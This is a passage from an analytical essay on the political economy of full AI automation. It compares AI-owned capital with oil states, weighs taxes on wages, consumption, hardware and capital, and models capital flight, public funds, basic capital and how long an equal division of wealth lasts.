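The model helps explain why rich people might disagree about a basic income, but it is much less useful for full automation. It assumes that ordinary people still earn something from simple labour and that the oligarchs' purchases are too small to matter. If the owners of mines, chip factories and robots mainly sold to each other, they wouldn't need the public as customers. Even in the generous case, the owners keep their companies and the public receives only cash.

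### Whether AI would act like oil

The comparison with oil states can be tested, unlike most arguments about the future. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner describe two decades of research claiming that states with oil are more likely to be autocratic, have weak bureaucracies, suffer civil conflict and grow slowly. In the most influential study, from 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic. One explanation is that a government with oil money owes its citizens less because it can avoid taxing them, and that it can afford both generous handouts and a large police force.

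Ross, in *Politics of the resource curse*, quotes a definition of a "rentier state", which lives on income from a resource. Foreigners pay for the resource, the money goes directly to the state, and only a few people work to produce the resource. America's AI industry fits only the last part well. Many of its customers are American, and companies collect the money, so the government still has to tax somebody. A small country that charged foreign companies to run data centres on its land would be much closer to an oil state.

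Comparing countries that have oil with countries that don't can mislead, because Saudi Arabia might have been an autocracy without oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed the same countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that this was true only until the 1970s, when foreign companies still kept much of the profit. They argued that after governments took over their oil industries, oil helped autocracies avoid becoming democratic.

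If Ross and Andersen are right, the danger depends on who receives the money. Nationalising AI companies, or taxing them so heavily that the state relied on the revenue, could make a government less dependent on its citizens. This is a drawback of public ownership and a reason to pay citizens directly or give them their own shares. However, the evidence mostly concerns autocracies that stayed autocratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

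Owners may also fear democracy more when they can't move their capital. Von Knebel describes a theory by the political scientist Carles Boix, in which people with movable capital tolerate elections because they can escape high taxes. Owners of oil fields or data centres can't, so they have more reason to resist giving poor people the vote. A democratic government could tax data centres more easily because they can't be moved, but their owners would also have a stronger motive to weaken that government.

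In one respect, the problem would be worse with advanced AI than it is in oil states, whose rulers still need human soldiers, police and officials. When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about 130 billion dollars of new spending on housing, jobs and benefits to keep the peace. With an automated army, he might have offered much less.

### Power to disrupt

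Trammell and Patel accept that a robotic army could make revolts much easier to suppress. But they think democracy could survive, because people who aren't needed for production may still have power by "being sufficient for destruction". AI may enable many more people to do dangerous things, such as make biological weapons. They don't recommend that people keep power through blackmail, but want societies to find a safer way to keep it widespread. They compare this to how people started going to the gym when work became less physical and no longer kept them fit.

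The *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author who replied to them was unconvinced. Biological weapons kill people but don't damage machines, so they threaten a state less as machines take over its work. If ordinary people could cause disasters, the state would also have a strong reason to watch or control them. Predictive policing might stop a revolt before it began.

This is a strong objection to relying on weapons. Another is that one person with a grudge could release a virus, whereas a strike needs thousands of people to cooperate, which restrains those with unreasonable demands.

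The objection has less force against the switches that Trammell and Ho imagined, because citizens could use them to shut down pieces of the owners' equipment directly. Suppose the citizens in the worked example could switch off machines worth 20 whenever the owners turned to repression. Repression would then cost 23.8 instead of 3.8, and conceding 20 would again be cheaper. But the owners would first have to accept the switches, and they could later bypass them or build machines without them.

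### Support for people who don't work

Trammell and Ho's reply relies less on threats. They note that rich countries already support many people who don't work, and they see no law of nature against this continuing indefinitely. Each rich person would keep paying taxes because courts funded by everyone else's taxes would punish anyone who evaded them. In principle, a tax system could survive this way even if the people who received the money had no power.

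They admit that the same logic would support a much less reassuring arrangement, in which robot owners voluntarily make payments to everybody else because each expects the other owners to pay. Nobody proposes to rely on these payments, which a shock could end or the owners could renegotiate.

Pensioners are the largest group that rich countries support, but they are weaker evidence of lasting generosity than they seem, because they vote in large numbers, have usually paid into the system, and are supported by workers who expect to become pensioners themselves. Support for severely disabled people is better evidence, because many of them have never worked and they have few votes. But it comes from societies in which most adults work and could become disabled too. After full automation, a small group of owners would support everyone else and would have no reason to expect to change places with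 them.

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* gives a more political reason for optimism. Governments will have many chances to regulate AI before it becomes powerful, and could require models to obey the state rather than the company that made them. If several companies and governments had comparable AI, none could easily overthrow the rest, and normal democratic rules would still apply. Voters who reject wealth taxes now might change their minds once the rich are unemployed, immortal and no longer needed for economic growth. The essay describes government intervention as quite likely, though this depends on AI power remaining divided for long enough.

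### Why the order of events matters

Sterri argues in *AI and the Transition Paradox* that a replacement for wages is easier to design than to get adopted. In this account, workers won the welfare state through strikes, full employment and the elites' fear of revolution after 1917. If AI takes workers' jobs before a new system is adopted, they lose the power to demand one as their need for it grows.

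*Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens, 2013) supports part of this argument with a formal model. It shows that leaders who face no limits before they come to depend on resource revenue have little incentive to accept them after a windfall. This would explain why oil has been compatible with democracy in Norway, where parliament and the courts already constrained the government.

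People can also keep rights that they could no longer win. In the earlier example, the owners can repress for 3.8, so they would refuse a new demand for 20. But if citizens already had a constitutional right to the 20, overturning it might cost the owners 30, counting the disruption and the risk of failing. The owners would then leave the right in place, even though they no longer feared a revolt, because overturning it would cost them more than they would save.

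The argument fails if automation also lowers the cost of a coup too far. If a coup cost the owners 10, they would stage one to take back the 20. A legal right therefore protects people only if the machines that enforce the law are also bound by it. Control over automated police and armies is thus at least as important as any particular benefit, and it is easier to secure while soldiers and engineers can still refuse to cooperate.

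History contains examples of both outcomes. Armies in rich countries have needed far fewer men since the 1970s, yet no rich democracy has taken the vote away from people it no longer conscripts, though top tax rates did fall. Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War but mostly lost it in practice within a generation of the federal troops' withdrawal. The constitutional amendment protecting their right to vote stayed in force, but it did little for Black Southerners until Congress relied on it to pass the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

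Acting early is also risky. Acemoglu and Robinson find that a completed transfer of assets can make democracy more stable, since a more equal society has less reason to fight over taxes, but that the expectation of a transfer can provoke a coup. Land reform takes time, and owners who see it coming may act before they lose their property. Fear of land reform contributed to the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. In Chile, former owners got back 43% of the land that Salvador Allende's government had expropriated, or kept it out of the reform by other means.

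A slow transfer of AI shares would face the same problem, and owners might become better able to resist it every year. A quick transfer would give them less time to resist but frighten them more. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that a constitution could calm the rich by limiting how much a majority may tax them, if people expect the limit to last. California's Proposition 42 is one such limit, though billionaires got it without offering anything in return. A similar limit on taxing AI fortunes might persuade their owners to accept elections, but it would rule out much of the levelling that voters could otherwise choose.

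## Economic models of taxing and sharing capital after full automation

A government with the votes and the power to tax owners of capital would still need a workable tax. Rich countries now raise most of their revenue by taxing wages and what people buy with them. Economists have started to model what could replace those taxes after full automation, how the replacements would affect growth, and whether a more equal division of capital would last. Nearly all of these models leave out whether owners would allow such taxes.

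### Taxes that shrink along with wages

Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* divides the future into two stages. In the first, machines take over most work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, most output goes into building more machines, because AI systems make the decisions or the few people who own them already have all they want.

Taxes on wages fail in the first stage. Let L be labour's share of national income, and let ε be the percentage by which people work less when the part of their pay they keep falls by 1%. The most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of national income, is

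L / (1 + εL)

With ε at 0.5, a tax on wages can raise at most 46% of national income when labour gets 60% of that income, 18% when labour gets 20%, and 5% when labour gets 5%. Taxes in the United States come to about 25% of GDP, so a tax on wages could not raise that much once labour's share had fallen to 20%.

Korinek and Lockwood would then rely on taxing consumption, since a consumption tax applies to spending wherever the money comes from. They calculate that a sales tax of 37.5% could raise all of America's current revenue, because people consume about two thirds of national income. In the second stage, consumption also shrinks as a share of national income. If it fell to a tenth, raising the same revenue would take a sales tax of 250%, so the state would have to tax capital itself.

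### Why income may end up with hardware

The economists Jakub Growiec, Klaus Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka look more closely at which kind of capital would earn the money. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, output depends on physical capital (K) and on the instructions that operate it, which come from human thought (H) and from AI:

Output = F(K, G(H, AI))

Physical capital here includes chips and robots as well as buildings and tools, while AI means only the software. Hardware and the instructions for using it are complements, like hammers and hands in Trammell and Patel's example. As long as some essential tasks still need a person, human thought is scarce and wages hold up. Under full automation, AI can supply all the instructions, and its owners can copy it onto whatever hardware exists. Hardware becomes the scarce input, so income goes to its owners.

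Suppose hardware and instructions each earn half of all income, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If instructions become ten times as plentiful relative to hardware, hardware's share rises to 91%, and if they become a hundred times as plentiful, it rises to 99%.

This is why Growiec and colleagues expect revenue from a tax on AI services to shrink over time. The best-known version is a token tax, a charge on the units of text that AI models process. At first it might reduce inequality more than a tax on hardware would, because few people own AI companies and software's share of national income could rise sharply for a while. But if that share eventually falls to 1%, a 50% tax on it would raise only 0.5% of national income.

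The prediction requires AI's instructions to keep growing faster than hardware, but the paper also assumes that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, which would leave hardware's share below 100%. The prediction also requires software to be cheap. The computer scientist Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, assumes instead that a few companies can keep charging far more than their models cost to run. In his simulation, competition drives down the return on robots, and the owners of the AI models receive the lasting profit, about 13% of output.

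Wossnig's reason is that anyone can rent similar chips, while the best models and their brands are hard to reproduce. But he assumes, rather than derives, that the profit will last, and he shows that it would disappear if free models caught up with the best ones, leaving nothing to tax. A government could tax AI companies' excess profits while they last, but it would be unwise to promise lifelong payments that depend on them. Such a tax might also raise too little at first. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, a tax on an AI monopolist's profits can compensate displaced workers only once AI has improved enough.

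Land is a more dependable tax base because its owners can't move it or make less of it. But a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the resources earn, and Trammell and Patel put those earnings at no more than about 5% of income. They expect that share to stay low until robot factories and solar panels begin to crowd the planet.

For hardware, Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which governments cap the production of robots and computing power and auction permits to build them. This resembles a tax on capital, but companies pay before they build, so they have less chance to hide assets.

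### What a tax on capital does to growth

Today, a tax that discourages saving makes a country poorer but doesn't permanently slow its growth. In the standard textbook model, if capital earns a third of income and people save a fifth less, the economy ends up about 11% smaller than it would otherwise have been, then grows as fast as before. Long-run growth comes from better technology, because adding machines without adding workers raises output by less and less. Trammell and Patel point out that once machines no longer need workers, a tax that reduces saving lowers growth for as long as the tax lasts.

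If capital earns 30% a year and owners reinvest everything, the economy grows 30% a year. If the government taxes this income at 20% and the public spends the revenue, growth falls to 24%. After ten years the economy is 38% smaller than it would have been without the tax, and after thirty years 76% smaller. Simulations in *Growth versus equity in a stochastic multiplicative wealth model* (2026) show the same trade-off in a simpler setting, where average wealth grows more slowly under a 12% tax than under a 3% tax.

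This is a real drawback, but many people would accept it, since an economy that grows 24% a year still doubles about every three years. The state could also reinvest the revenue through a public fund, so that capital keeps growing under a different owner, although private owners would still have less reason to save. Stopping automation altogether would slow growth far more. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds that a tax that stops automation supports the wages of exposed workers at the expense of growth in productivity and capital. Without redistribution, though, total consumption in the model rises while low-skilled households with little wealth consume less.

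A flat tax on consumption avoids the growth problem because it doesn't lower the return on investment. Suppose an owner can spend 150 today, or invest it at 30% and spend 195 next year. With a 50% sales tax, the money buys 100 worth of goods today or 130 next year, so the return is still 30%. A 50% tax on capital income would instead leave the owner with 150 today or 172.50 next year, which cuts the return to 15%.

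The sales tax takes a third of whatever the owner eventually spends. Korinek and Lockwood show that, in an economy without wages, this is equivalent to taking a third of everyone's capital at the start. A permanent sales tax therefore works like a capital levy, except that nobody has to value the property and owners choose when to pay. In theory, a high enough rate would make everyone's consumption almost equal if the revenue were shared equally.

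A flat consumption tax would not make ownership equal. Someone who saves nearly everything pays almost no tax for decades, while still holding shares and casting the votes attached to them. Over a lifetime, the tax also takes the same fraction of wealth from patient and impatient owners, so the patient ones' share of wealth still grows. This is why Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become completely concentrated even under a flat tax. Preventing that would require a tax that takes a larger fraction of wealth from richer people over their lifetimes. A progressive consumption tax might do this, but rich people could postpone their spending in the hope that a later government would cut the rate.

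Trammell and Patel also favour heavy taxes on large inheritances. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances discourages saving less than other taxes on capital do. But they expect more wealth to end up in trusts and foundations, which don't leave inheritances to tax.

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, the state must decide how much to tax AI-owned capital each year, much as a forester decides how much to cut. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%, no matter how productive the capital is. If people care more about smoothing their consumption over time and capital earns 20%, the best rate is about 11%. At that return, an 11% tax gives people more than a 4% tax for the first fourteen years and less in every year after.

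### How fast capital could leave

All these calculations assume that the capital stays where the government can tax it. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor leaves the existing machines there but puts all new investment into the other. If each country starts with 1 unit and the investor reinvests a return of r a year, the total after t years is 2(1 + r)^t. The low-tax country has twice as much as the high-tax country when the total reaches 3, which happens when

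(1 + r)^t = 1.5

Capital moves faster if the investor replaces worn-out machines only in the low-tax country. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30% of their value a year. The table shows returns after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out machines.

| Yearly return | Time if machines don't wear out | Time if they lose 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 years | 1 year |
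| 30% | 1½ years | 8 months |
| 100% | 7 months | 5 months |

Past experience with wealth taxes is a poor guide to the risk that owners will stay at home but build their factories elsewhere, because it mostly concerns where owners live and what they declare. Factories today need workers nearby, but fully automated ones could be built in an empty desert, and perhaps eventually in international waters or space.

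But new investment needs land, electricity and chips. If grid connections and chip deliveries let the low-tax country expand its capital stock by at most 20% a year, doubling it takes nearly four years, even if capital could earn 100% a year. The rest of the investment has to go elsewhere or wait. A country with spare power and permitted sites could charge investors for them, until the next-best site became cheaper. These bottlenecks also make the fastest scenarios less likely, because capital can't double every year if nobody can build that quickly. Governments would have several years to act, though robots that could build power stations and chip factories would gradually remove the bottlenecks.

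Countries could use that time to agree on a common tax. Trammell and Patel mention a precedent from 2010, when the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on their American payments unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. The threat worked because Switzerland depended on America far more than the reverse. After full automation, a tax haven could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. If a haven and a group of taxing countries started at the same size, and the haven grew 30% a year while the group grew 24%, the haven would be about four times as large after thirty years. An agreement would therefore have to come early and include the countries that supply the chips.

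Recent disputes over digital taxes are discouraging. As Wossnig recounts, Canada repealed its digital services tax and India dropped a similar levy, both under American pressure. The United States, the strongest country, used its leverage to stop others from taxing its companies.

Countries that import AI have the most to lose. In Wossnig's simulation of such a country, the foreign AI company takes its profit out as a licence fee, which ordinary company tax barely touches. A 15% tax on robot income raises 1.5% of output, and a 10% levy on AI revenue raises 3.7%. Without either tax, the foreign company reinvests its profit locally and foreigners end up owning 69% of the country's capital. The levy reduces this to 51%. The exact numbers mean little, because Wossnig assumed the size of the profit and let foreigners spend it only on local assets. But customers are harder to move than factories,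 so a tax on local sales is hard to avoid unless the company can book those sales elsewhere.

### Cash, public funds and individual assets

The state can pay out the money it raises or use it to buy capital for its citizens. The main schemes differ in who controls the capital and in how a later government could undo them.

| Scheme | Who controls the capital | How a later government could end it |
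|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Private owners | Stop the payment, or let growth outpace it |
| Public wealth fund | Whoever runs the fund | Sell the shares, or spend the income on something else |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens, if their shares carry votes | Tax, buy out or confiscate millions of holdings |
| Individual machines with off switches | Citizens, directly | Remove the switches, or build machines without them |

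A basic income is the easiest to effectively cancel, because it shrinks relative to average income if the government doesn't raise it. If the payment starts at 20% of average income and average income grows 20% a year, an unchanged payment is worth about 3% of average income after ten years. Growiec and colleagues therefore want to link the payment to total capital income. In their framework, a 100% tax on capital income, with the revenue shared equally, would give people the same incomes as equal ownership. But the old owners would still own the capital and would have a strong incentive to lobby for smaller payments.

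Trammell and Ho point out that a public fund, such as the one in Senator Sanders's bill, could give citizens more influence than individually owned shares, because it can vote as one large shareholder. This advantage lasts only while citizens control the government that runs the fund.

The fund also has to reinvest enough, because the more it gives people to spend, the faster its share of capital shrinks. A fund that owns half of all capital, earns 30% a year and pays out everything would own only 7% after ten years if private owners reinvested everything. If it paid out only a third of its income, its share would still fall to 31%. Profits that companies keep and reinvest don't cause this problem, because they raise the value of every share equally.

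Universal basic capital has the same weakness, and people might also sell their holdings, as many Russians did with their privatisation vouchers. Growiec and colleagues say that it works only if people can't transfer their holdings. But an asset that nobody can sell or borrow against is closer to a pension right than to ordinary property, and a legislature might find it easier to change.

Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for the state to give people a stake in capital instead of cash they could use to buy shares. People who grew up expecting to live on wages might save too little. Widespread ownership might protect everyone from domination by a few, including those who would rather have spent the money. And a large fund can invest more cheaply, or in private companies that small savers can't invest in. The second reason seems the strongest after full automation, because each person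 who sells makes it slightly easier for somebody else to gain control, and the sale price doesn't reflect this.

The off switches that Trammell and Ho imagined, which might also let citizens direct or destroy their machines, would be the hardest scheme to cancel. Besides winning a vote, the government would have to physically disable millions of devices, and their owners would notice. Trammell and Ho admit that a badly designed scheme would carry immense risks. An enemy who gained control of the switches could shut down much of the economy. The switches would also lose their power unless the state kept fitting them to new machines, because machines that lose 30% of their value a year keep only 3% of it after ten years.

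Korinek and Lockwood give a reason to acquire shares early, whoever holds them. The shares pay most if AI replaces workers, which is also when revenue from taxes on wages collapses. If AI disappoints, the shares pay little, but wages and the taxes on them remain. The shares therefore act as insurance, provided that people buy them before the price reflects the outcome.

### Whether an equal division lasts

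Suppose a government divided all capital equally once, and afterwards one person in ten reinvested all their returns while everyone else reinvested three fifths of theirs. That tenth would own half of all capital after 114 years if capital earned 5% a year, or after 23 years if it earned 30%.

Simulations support the view that the effect of dividing capital once fades. In *Emergent inequality and endogenous dynamics in a simple behavioral macroeconomic model* (2019), 100 households start with equal capital and come to save at different rates. Dividing the same total unequally at the start led to the same long-run pattern. Even agents with identical rules and wealth can diverge. In *Inequality in a model of capitalist economy* (2024), Borba, Gonçalves and Anteneodo start everybody off unemployed and equally rich, and two classes soon form. But their model describes an economy with jobs, so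 it reveals less about full automation.

Luck alone is enough to undo equality. *Far from equilibrium* (2016) sets out a simple equation in which a person's wealth x changes each year by

x × (average growth + luck) − τ × (x − average wealth)

Here τ is the fraction of everyone's wealth that is pooled and shared equally each year. *Ergodicity breaking in wealth dynamics* (2021) shows that when τ is zero, inequality never stops rising. *Dynamics of reallocation within India's income distribution* (2019) applies the equation to the incomes of 1,000 simulated people who start equal. Without redistribution, their incomes diverge indefinitely, but with τ at 10%, they stay within a stable range around a rising average. A flat wealth tax has a similar effect in *A Fokker-Planck approach to a stochastic multiplicative wealth model with taxation* (2026).

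So the state has to keep dividing capital, at a rate that depends on how fast capital grows. The next table uses the saving rates from the example above instead of luck. Each year the state takes a fraction of everybody's capital and divides it equally. People keep what they receive and save as before.

| Yearly tax on capital | Savers' eventual share, 5% return | Savers' eventual share, 30% return |
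|---|---|---|
| None | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100% |
| 2% | 30% | 81% |
| 5% | 15% | 55% |
| 10% | 12% | 28% |

A 2% tax would hold the savers, who are a tenth of the population, to 30% of all capital at today's returns, but would leave them with 81% at a 30% return. A 10% tax would limit their share much more, but it would also move capital to people who save less, so the economy would grow about 21% a year instead of nearly 30%. If people sold or spent what they received, the savers would end up with a larger share.

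Wossnig simulates 2,000 households, some of which earn persistently higher returns than others. Without taxes, the Gini for wealth settles at about 0.63. An income tax that pays for a basic income lowers it to 0.58, while a 2% yearly wealth tax lowers it to 0.15, even though some owners hide wealth or move it abroad. Wossnig warns that real taxes would achieve less, because owners in the model hand over shares without affecting prices. The state also keeps many of these shares and gradually becomes the majority owner, so part of the equality comes from there being less private wealth to divide, as in the Soviet Union.

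Wossnig finds that final inequality is higher the later the tax begins, and that each further delay raises it by more than the one before. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) models random trading in which part of the tax revenue flows back to the largest investors. In that model, a tax introduced after the Gini had reached 0.69 lowered it only to 0.57.

The simulated economies are crude, but a model fitted to American data also suggests that continuing taxes matter. *Sources of U.S. Wealth Inequality* (Hubmer, Krusell and Smith, 2020) finds that the most important cause of the rise in wealth inequality since the late 1970s was that taxes became much less progressive. More unequal pay and the falling labour share explain far less of the rise.
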